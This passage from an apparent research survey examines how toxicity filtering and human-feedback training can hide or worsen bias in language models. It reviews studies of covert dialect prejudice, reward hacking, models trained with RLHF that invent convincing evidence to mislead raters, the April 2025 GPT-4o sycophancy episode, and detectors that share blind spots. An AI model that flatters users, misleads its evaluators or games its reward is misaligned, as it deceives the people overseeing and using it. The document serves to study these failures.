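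Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured this loss in a larger GPT-2. They used four methods, again none of them reward training: further training on non-toxic comments, steering, output filtering, and GeDi, which combines the model's next-word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained to avoid toxicity.

They first measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 50 tokens. Steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose more on tweets in African American English than on their white-aligned equivalents. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on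 African American English as on white-aligned English, and with the strongest GeDi setting it was almost 400 times as high.

Crowdworkers noticed the difference too when they compared each method's continuations with those of plain GPT-2, using 50 openings in each dialect. They found the new continuations less toxic, but the quality was consistently worse after openings in African American English. The largest drop was in how well the text stayed on topic. The team trained on online comments and tested on tweets, which may explain some of the general loss in quality. They attribute the gap between dialects mainly to training data in which people had labelled African American English toxic too often.

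Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they filtered the training data. Their original model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but filtering made it worse at predicting text about the women. Among four ethnic groups, the model had been best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and its predictions for that group worsened the most. It was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than white-aligned tweets, and filtering widened the gap.

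Perspective also rated the filtered model as more likely to write something toxic after an opening in African American English, by 22% to 14%. Human raters found no such difference. Someone relying on Perspective alone would have concluded that the model needed more filtering of African American English, even though it was already losing its ability to handle that dialect.

Measures of how well a model predicts text can miss such damage too. Suppose a filter rejects almost everything about women but always leaves a text at least a small chance, ε, of getting through. Each text then keeps at least ε times its original probability, so the average loss per token rises by no more than

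log(1/ε) / n

where n is the number of tokens in the text. If ε is one in a hundred million and the text has 500 tokens, the rise is at most 0.04. The model's output would contain almost nothing about women, but its loss would barely change.

Reward training could do the same kind of damage if the classifier had the same bias. In DeepMind's data, tweets in African American English had an average Perspective score of 0.36, against 0.26 for white-aligned tweets. If a developer used the negative of this score as the reward, and two equally harmless versions of a sentence differed by the same 0.10, the best policy would make the African American English version less likely. Its odds relative to the other version would fall by a factor of about 2.7 with β at 0.1, and about 150 with β at 0.02. This would be reward hacking by the usual definition, since the score would improve while the model became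 worse for some of its users.

It is still unclear whether Faal's more careful reward model avoids this. Faal and colleagues reported perplexity, which stayed close to the original GPT-2's for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 for religion. However, they measured it on text the models had written. The other two studies measured how well models predicted text people had written, which is a better test of whether a model can still handle a dialect or a subject. Faal's team also didn't test any dialect.

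### Why a separate detector is not enough

Once a detector has helped to train a model, a good score from it is no longer independent evidence that the model is safe. Training can raise the score by making the text safer or by producing text that the detector misclassifies. Welbl and colleagues therefore used one classifier to filter outputs and another to evaluate them.

How much a second detector helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses 10% of toxic text and training removes everything the first one catches, the only toxic text left is what the first one missed. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will still catch 90% of that text. If they miss the same texts, the second will catch none of it, and the model will appear to produce no toxic text. We can't tell which case applies from the second detector's accuracy on ordinary text, and classifiers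 trained on similar comments are likely to share many mistakes.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, builds in this separation by using a large model as a judge only during evaluation. It also applies the training reward to outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, to check whether the reward favours answers that the judge labels as hacked. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends checking for reward hacking whenever developers optimise a model against an imperfect reward. It also recommends reporting how evaluators decided what counted as an exploit and whether closing the loophole stopped the behaviour. But a judge that is itself a language model may miss the same politely worded prejudice that the reward misses.

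People can catch a detector's mistakes because their own can be different, but which mistakes they find depends on which texts they read. Reading the texts it flags reveals its false alarms. To find harm that it misses, they need to read many texts that it scores as safe. If one in 500 of those is harmful, a random sample of 300 will contain no harmful texts more than half the time.

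## Does bias survive when its open expression is trained away?

Some prejudices show only across many answers, like GPT-3's association of competence with men, so reading answers one at a time won't reveal them. Researchers test for this covert bias by changing one detail of a prompt, such as a name or a dialect, and comparing the responses. Models that speak well of every group when asked directly often show bias on these tests. There is fairly good evidence that feedback training can leave covert bias in place. The evidence that it makes covert bias worse is weaker, and the main studies don't trace any increase to the reward.

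### Prejudice against a dialect

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects with matched-guise experiments, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models, using tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standardized American English (SAE) and prompts that never mentioned race. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE version begins "I am so happy".

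The team used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, which isolate the effect of dialect, and also about 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, which are closer to what a model would meet in practice. The results were similar, so the team pooled them. Each tweet went into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be", and the team measured the probability of various adjectives coming next. For the translated pairs, an adjective's score is

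q = average of log( P(adjective | AAE text) / P(adjective | SAE text) )

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. To measure overt stereotypes, the team replaced the tweets with words such as "Black" and "White".

The adjectives came from surveys, starting in 1933, in which Americans picked the traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups. The table shows the five adjectives that three of the models associated most strongly with Black people and with AAE, as listed in the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

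| Model | Black people, named openly | Speakers of AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

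The covert stereotypes matched the 1933 survey most closely and were even less favourable than the ones people gave then. To check whether the models were reacting to non-standard English in general, Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with random errors. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against mistakes could adequately explain the results. Single features of AAE, such as "finna" for the near future, were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and text with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

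The team then had the models match speakers to 84 occupations. On average, an occupation was about 4.5% less likely after AAE than after SAE (a mean score of −0.046). Professor and economist were among the occupations most strongly associated with SAE, and cook and guard were among those most strongly associated with AAE. The association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in the occupations' prestige.

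In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant that had nothing to do with any crime. In the first, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of SAE speakers of an unspecified crime. In the second, the defendant had committed murder, and the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of SAE speakers. The team left out other evidence because it would have obscured the effect of dialect, so these gaps show that dialect can influence a decision, but not how much it would matter in a case with real evidence.

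### Did human feedback hide the prejudice?

Hofmann and colleagues compared the original GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) to see what human feedback changed. They measured the strength of a stereotype as the average score of the adjectives from the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of all the others. They also measured how favourable the top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

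| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of overt stereotypes | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Favourability of overt stereotypes | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Strength of covert stereotypes | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability of covert stereotypes | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly. A covert strength of 0.153 means switching from SAE to AAE raises the odds of a stereotyped adjective, relative to the other adjectives, by about 17%. The figure for GPT-3.5 is about 21%.

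Human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, as the study's abstract says, because the overt stereotypes improved. The comparison doesn't establish the paper's other claim, that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. With only nine prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the strength of covert prejudice runs from about −0.02 to +0.09, which is anything from a fall of a sixth to a rise of more than half.

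The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reward training, because OpenAI's changes between the two models included supervised training on examples as well as PPO. A gap between overt and covert stereotypes can appear without human feedback. RoBERTa and T5, two older models trained without it, also associated flattering adjectives with Black people and insulting ones with AAE.

Hofmann and colleagues argue that covert stereotypes survive because filtering and feedback training don't cover them. Developers recognise overt racism, so they filter it out of the training data and train against it. Few are aware of prejudice against a dialect, and common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE equally.

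The formula for the best policy gives a rough way to check that explanation. Training multiplies the probability of each adjective by exp(r/β), up to a constant that cancels when we subtract one group of adjectives from the other. What remains is

change in covert strength = g / β

where g is the extra score that the reward model gives to stereotyped adjectives, compared with the others, when the speaker uses AAE instead of SAE. In other words, g is the reward model's own prejudice against the dialect. If β were 0.1, a g of just 0.05 points would have raised the covert strength from 0.153 to 0.653. The observed change corresponds to a g of about 0.003. So either the reward model was almost neutral about these stereotypes, or training never came close enough to such prompts for its preferences to matter. Both would be coverage gaps. (This treats the whole difference between the two models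 as the work of a perfect optimiser, which it certainly wasn't.)

### What training leaves inside the model

A model can also stop producing openly toxic text without losing the internal machinery that produces it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found this in a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers. For each token, the model carries a list of 1,024 numbers, x, from layer to layer. Every layer contains 4,096 units, and each unit compares x with its own stored pattern k and adds its own stored vector v to x in proportion to the match. Together the units of one layer add

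f(x · k₁) · v₁ + f(x · k₂) · v₂ + …

where f is close to zero if the match is poor.

To find the units that promote toxic text, the team trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal numbers, which it did with 94% accuracy. They picked out the 128 vectors v that pointed closest to the classifier's toxic direction. Some of these made swear words more likely, and others promoted insults such as "idiots" and "losers". On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw very toxic continuations, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting one of these vectors in the last layer lowered it to 0.305.

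The team then trained the model with DPO on pairs of texts. The preferred text in each pair was an ordinary GPT-2 continuation, and the rejected text was one they had steered towards toxicity. After about 6,000 pairs, the average toxicity score had fallen to 0.208, and the model was only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The toxic vectors and the model's other weights had barely changed. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted x, so it matched the patterns of the toxic units less closely, and those units, though still in the model, were less active. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it. They suspect that the KL penalty is the reason.

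The result shows that a lower toxicity score is weak evidence that training has removed a model's underlying ability to produce toxic language. This wasn't reward hacking, since the training was supposed to reduce toxicity and did. A model may also need some representation of toxic language to recognise abuse, so keeping one isn't necessarily bad.

The study examined only open toxicity in one small model. It didn't test whether covert stereotypes survive in the same way. A penalty that preserves most of what a model learned in pretraining would presumably preserve those too, unless changing them led to better feedback.

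### Do association tests predict decisions?

The best-known test of covert bias in people is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly they sort words into paired categories. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, devised a version for chatbots, and the journal PNAS later published the work as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. A model has no comparable reaction time to measure, so they gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two names after each. If the names are Julia and Ben and the words concern weddings or offices, the score is

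bias = (share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern offices) − 1

The score is 1 if the model sorts every word according to the stereotype, 0 if it shows no preference and −1 if it reverses the stereotype completely.

The team tested eight models, including GPT-4, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 had done very well on existing tests of open bias. For example, when a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer, it responded that it didn't 98% of the time. But when the team asked it to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, the team found significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

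The team also had the models make decisions, since a word game harms nobody. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. The models declined only about 20% of the decision tasks. When the team asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly failed to detect any, which suggests that using a language model as a filter wouldn't help much here.

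Researchers disagree about whether the word test predicts such decisions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that research on this has had mixed results, both for language models and for people. In their own analysis of GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer could have influenced its second. For example, it might put Julia in charge of the wedding workshop because it had just written "Julia" beside "wedding".

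The bias was also much weaker when each prompt asked GPT-4 about only one person. GPT-4 answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities. A choice between two people reveals slight preferences, because one of them must get the better job even if the model rates them almost equally. The comparison can therefore detect a small bias, but it doesn't measure its size well. The harm also depends on how people use a model, since a program that ranks applicants against each other is more exposed to this bias than one that checks each applicant against fixed requirements.

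### Has the gap narrowed in newer models?

Later tests also found covert bias. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied a similar decision test to medicine. About 66% of the valid decisions were discriminatory, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model. ChatGPT-4o judged a white patient more likely than a Black patient to follow medical advice, despite having no evidence about how either behaved. The bias was weaker in decisions than in word associations, as it was in the work by Bai and colleagues. The unequal treatment of Muslims that Mohammad and Sheikh found in 2026 is another example of covert bias.

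These results show that the problem didn't end with GPT-4, but not whether it is getting better or worse. The studies used different groups, decisions and scales, and a forced choice about patients can't be compared with a probability after a tweet. Measuring a trend would require giving the same prompts to successive models. In earlier work, Hofmann and colleagues found that the larger models they tested were better at processing AAE and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice.

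Developers have also had few tested remedies for covert bias. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, describe research on reducing it as still limited. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that methods aimed at explicit bias may not affect implicit associations.

### Can alignment make covert bias worse?

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that bias can survive when its open expression is trained away. The study compared the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Both had the same pretraining data, so the comparison is cleaner than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

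Explicit prompts asked the model how far it agreed with statements such as "black is related to a revolver and white to a wallet". Implicit prompts asked it only to match the words. Alignment reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on the explicit prompts but raised them from 64.1% to 91.4% on the implicit prompts, where 50% would be unbiased.

Sun and colleagues think the aligned model did not detect that the implicit prompts might be about race. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, its biased answers fell to 38.5%. When they specified that the words meant colours, 93.6% of its answers were biased, almost the same as with no clarification. They suggest that alignment gives a model safeguards that work when it represents race, but also makes it less likely to represent race when the context is ambiguous.

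The researchers tested whether the smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, treats "black" and "white" in implicit prompts as races or colours. They took the model's internal representation of the word from an implicit prompt, inserted it into a question about whether a word refers to race or colour, and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The score is the change for "colour" minus the change for "race", so it is positive if the model treats the word as a colour. The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ordinary implicit prompts, 0.189 on prompts plainly about colours and −0.345 on prompts that used names. The base model scored −0.022 on the ordinary prompts, so it treated the two meanings about equally.

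If the explanation is right, making the model notice race should reduce the bias. Inserting the internal numbers from a prompt clearly about race lowered biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms lowered them to 42.4%. The fine-tuning also reduced explicit bias, although some versions of the fine-tuned model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time.

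The interventions support the proposed mechanism, but not conclusively. The fine-tuning examples included statements about racial disparities at work, so they may have taught the model directly to avoid stereotypes. Inserting the internal numbers avoided that problem but had a much smaller effect. Before any intervention, the aligned 8-billion-parameter model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it wasn't a good example of a model that is fair on the surface and biased underneath.

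The word test also may not measure racism at all. If a model is treating "black" as a colour, it may match the word with "guilty" because of how English idioms use the colour. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for text people will read, but it means the rise to 91.4% isn't clear evidence of greater hostility to Black people. With names, which are much less ambiguous, the aligned model showed no anti-Black bias.

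Part of the rise could also come from the model following instructions better. If both models had the same underlying association, but the base model did the matching task properly on only a third of the prompts and answered the rest at random, about 64% of its answers would be biased, which is what Sun and colleagues found. This wouldn't explain why the two versions of the smaller model represented the words so differently, so I would not dismiss Sun and colleagues' explanation.

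Even a real increase might not be reward hacking. Perhaps human raters rewarded answers that avoided racial stereotypes, and the model learned to earn that reward partly by not registering race. The biased word pairs would then be a side effect of training and need not have scored well themselves. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the reward favoured the biased pairs. They also compared only the start and end of alignment, so their results don't show which stage caused the change.

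### Measuring bias after each stage

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured the effects of each training stage separately. The researchers trained four open models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses and then went through either PPO or DPO. The researchers tested the models before training, after the imitation stage and at the end.

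Toxicity hardly changed overall. It rose slightly during imitation and fell again during PPO or DPO. According to the team, the models learned some toxicity by imitating the preferred responses, 5.7% of which were toxic. They then learned to avoid it from the comparisons, because more of the rejected responses (8.6%) were toxic.

To measure bias, the team showed the models 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 groups and asked whether they agreed. The share they agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%. OpenAI had found no such rise on its bias benchmarks for InstructGPT, and Sun and colleagues found that agreement fell steeply after Meta aligned Llama 3. The effect of feedback training on open bias evidently depends on the feedback.

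Most of the increase came during imitation, before any optimisation against a reward, so reward hacking can't explain most of it. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the data taught the models to agree with users. Another of their results fits this suggestion. They asked the models whether each of 983 immoral actions was against human morality. The models wrongly said no 56.8% of the time before training, but only about 40% afterwards. The team counts this as an improvement in ethics. But because the right answer was always yes, a model that had only become more likely to say yes would also do better on this test, and it would do worse on the one for stereotypes.

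The stereotype test also measures open agreement, so it can't show what happened to covert bias at each stage. None of these studies tracked covert bias through a single training run. Researchers could distinguish a coverage gap from reward hacking by repeating the dialect test after imitation and at several points during PPO, and by checking whether the reward model scores stereotyped answers higher when the speaker uses AAE.

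## Can human approval reward the harm it is meant to prevent?

People can judge answers in place of error-prone toxicity detectors, as they already do in RLHF, but they sometimes approve of an answer for bad reasons. Ziegler's labellers, for example, preferred copied summaries. Those summaries did no great harm, but approval of false, flattering or prejudiced answers could do much more. The evidence that training on approval produces such answers is strongest for flattery and weakest for prejudice.

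### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether feedback training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, 34 on average. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and learned first from example answers, then through PPO.

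The rewards stood in for human approval. For the questions, the team tried two reward models. One was specific to the task and trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other was general and trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they studied how people check code. People usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. This crude rule correlated better with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

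The team then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The team paid both groups more for correct judgements and did not tell them whether an output came from before or after PPO.

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
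|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only the problems that a model got wrong both before and after PPO, so it compares errors on the same problems.

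The raters' overall error rate rose, so they hadn't just become more generous. About half the answers were right with the general reward. If raters had simply accepted 10 percentage points more of both right and wrong answers, they would have made more mistakes on the wrong ones and equally fewer on the right ones, leaving their overall error rate about the same.

The raters' comments suggest that training made the models' errors harder to spot. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but before PPO the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After PPO, the model in one case invented economic statistics about open-access publishing, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code fell back on their own simple tests, which the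 faulty programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activations, but it did no better. It was very good at finding flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but little better than guessing on the code in this study.

### How much of this was a bug?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports serious problems in this experiment's code, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found when they set out to build on it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received only the first few hundred during training. GPT-4o, asked to compare the full and shortened passages, judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all and scored each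 argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

In these conditions the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward couldn't reliably favour it, so training could improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

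The researchers then corrected the general-reward setting. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model that could read longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but not the whole difference between the two experiments.

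The critique does not overturn all of the original finding. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and didn't ask people to judge the output. Their corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and those errors may still have become more convincing. In the programming task, they found a milder version of the same problem. Training cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might by itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

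Wen's team defends the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that common training software cuts off long texts and that real labellers don't have time to check long documents. That is true of a lot of labelling work, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and, according to the critique, never mentioned the missing text.

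I would treat the experiment as evidence about a special case, in which the reward carries almost no information about whether an answer is true. Training then improves only persuasion, and even people who have the passage in front of them accept more of the errors. The experiment isn't good evidence that RLHF usually has this effect. Some kinds of prejudice may come close to this case, since a labeller with a few minutes can rarely check a confident claim about how some group behaves.

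### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products optimised for feedback from users rather than paid labellers. The best-documented failure of this kind is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, including for people's mental health.

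OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

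A small change in weighting can have a large effect. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but suppose that the total reward is a weighted average of two scores. The main signal puts a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and user ratings put it 2 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer is behind overall:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4

If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer is ahead:

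0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

If the two answers were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the flattering answer 1.8% of the time with the first set of weights and 88% of the time with the second, even though the scores from each signal are unchanged.

OpenAI's tests failed to stop the release for several reasons:

- The automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
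- The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Here the users had done nothing wrong.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't among the problems they explicitly flagged, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

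OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions. The user trial was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that the new reward used. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a test of approval, just as one trained against a toxicity detector will do well on that detector.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that ChatGPT's answers were supportive but disingenuous as a result.

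If this account is right, the update was reward hacking in a very widely used product. Training made a kind of answer more common because it scored well, and OpenAI considered the result worse. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the user ratings contributed relative to the other changes.

OpenAI recognised the problem within days because the flattery was conspicuous. A prejudice that users share would be harder to notice, since they might rate it highly and have no reason to complain.

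### Bias that comes with better answers

People can also reward a prejudice they don't share if they prefer the biased answers for some other reason. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering*. The mechanism doesn't require the model to be aware of its training, although the name suggests scheming. It works because the comparisons are drawn from the model's own answers and record which answer won, but not why it won.

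The bias in the main experiment was a harmless habit of mentioning "AI". Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on two kinds of answer. One kind was accurate and safe and kept using the word. The other didn't use it, told the user to do something harmful and gave no warning. The model learned to mix the two, mainly when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair.

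The winner mentioned AI and the loser didn't in 41.2% of the pairs, while the reverse was true in only 0.12%. When 20 people repeated the exercise on 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%, so the pattern didn't depend on using a language model as the judge.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings gave the version with "AI" the higher score 76.9% of the time. GPT-4.1 had been choosing good answers, but the word was an easy feature to learn, and in almost every training pair where only one answer contained it, that answer was ranked higher.

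Optimisation with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 0.194 to 1.00, so by the end the model used it whether or not the prompt contained "can you". Best-of-n sampling raised the share from 0.20 with one draw to 0.60 with 16. The KL penalty did not prevent the increase under PPO, because β was only 0.001 and the word raised the reward by 0.61 points on average. With those values, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of an answer with the word, relative to an otherwise identical one without it, by e^610.

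As the bias grew, GPT-4.1 also preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more and more often. A developer who looked only at overall quality would have thought the training had succeeded.

The team repeated the best-of-n experiment with nine more serious biases, and all nine increased. These biases included claims that one gender is superior, populist claims that ordinary people are morally better than elites, praise for militarism, and advertising for brands such as Nike.

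### How often does bias go with quality?

Hahm and colleagues created the connection between bias and quality themselves and made it extremely strong, since hardly any labeller would prefer an answer that orders the user to do something dangerous. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, best-of-n sampling didn't increase the bias. When the biased answers were slightly better, the bias rate rose from 11.0% with one draw to 33.2% with 16. Bias therefore needs some advantage in quality to spread, but not a large one.

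Part of the effect comes from differences in answer quality rather than a fault in the reward model. Hahm and colleagues also tried four reward models from other developers, all of which scored answers without the word "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar. The bias still grew because the answers with the word were better, so even a reward model that ignored the word would have scored them higher.

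A more revealing test used two ordinary models in which the bias had no connection with quality. The team trained them with PPO against reward models that had learned from the tampered comparisons. When each model's answers were at their best, the bias rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Here the reward model's mistaken preference caused the increase, which was much smaller than in the main experiment. In a separate test with best-of-n sampling, the bias grew even when only 5% of the comparisons favoured it and the rest came from an ordinary dataset.

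As Hahm and colleagues say, it is an open question whether anything like this happens in normal training. They cite Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models trained to prefer truthful statements can show a political bias. This suggests that people's reasons for preferring an answer can become entangled with its politics, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how far a model trained on such a reward would shift.

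There is some evidence that human feedback normally discourages openly abusive text. In the comparisons that Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used, the rejected responses were toxic more often than the preferred ones. A similar count for politely worded prejudice would be more useful, because labellers are less likely to reject it on sight. To produce that count, people would need to read both responses in many pairs and mark the prejudiced ones, without knowing which response had been preferred.

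### Sparrow's stereotypes

Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained in 2022, gives some idea of what can happen when nobody plants a bias. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot, which has 70 billion parameters and answers factual questions. Raters picked the best of several replies and tried to make the model break one of 23 rules, such as a ban on stereotypes and other harmful generalisations about groups. The team trained separate reward models on the preferences and the rule violations, then optimised Sparrow for both.

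Under this deliberate pressure, Sparrow broke the rules in only 8% of conversations. But a rule about single statements can't prevent every bias. Glaese and colleagues point out that a model could always obey the rule and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists.

They therefore tested for bias in aggregate, with questions that a model can answer in a way that fits a stereotype or goes against it. If R answers fit the stereotype and C go against it, the lean is

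lean = (R − C) / (R + C)

which is 1 if every answer fits, −1 if none does and 0 if the two balance. One set of questions, BBQ, includes some with too little information to answer, where the model ought to reply that it doesn't know. For these, the bias score is

score = (share of questions on which the model fails to abstain) × lean

After reinforcement learning, the average score on these questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of the 11 categories. The increases were larger for age, disability and physical appearance. On Winogender, a test of how models link pronouns to occupations, the score rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10. On the harder part of Winobias, a similar test, the model was about 36 points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype, before and after training.

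Much of the increase in the BBQ score seems to have come from the model abstaining less often. Suppose the model has a constant lean of 0.2 toward stereotypes when it answers. If it abstains on 80 of 100 unanswerable questions, it gives 12 stereotyped answers and 8 that go against the stereotype, for a score of 0.04. If it abstains on only 60, it gives 24 and 16, and the score doubles to 0.08. The model makes twice as many unfounded guesses that fit stereotypes, even though it is no more inclined to them when it answers.

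Human preferences are a plausible reason for this, although Glaese and colleagues didn't test it. In ordinary conversation, people tend to find an answer more useful than "I don't know". If the reward model learned this preference, training would discourage abstaining in general, including on questions where any answer relies on a stereotype. Sparrow would then be a small, naturally occurring example of approval increasing bias, even if no rater approved of a stereotype. To confirm this, someone would have to check whether the preference reward model scored guesses above abstentions on the BBQ questions.

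### Competing for an audience

Companies also have reasons to train models on approval that have little to do with safety, such as selling more products, winning votes or holding people's attention. El and Zou (2025) simulated all three in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them.

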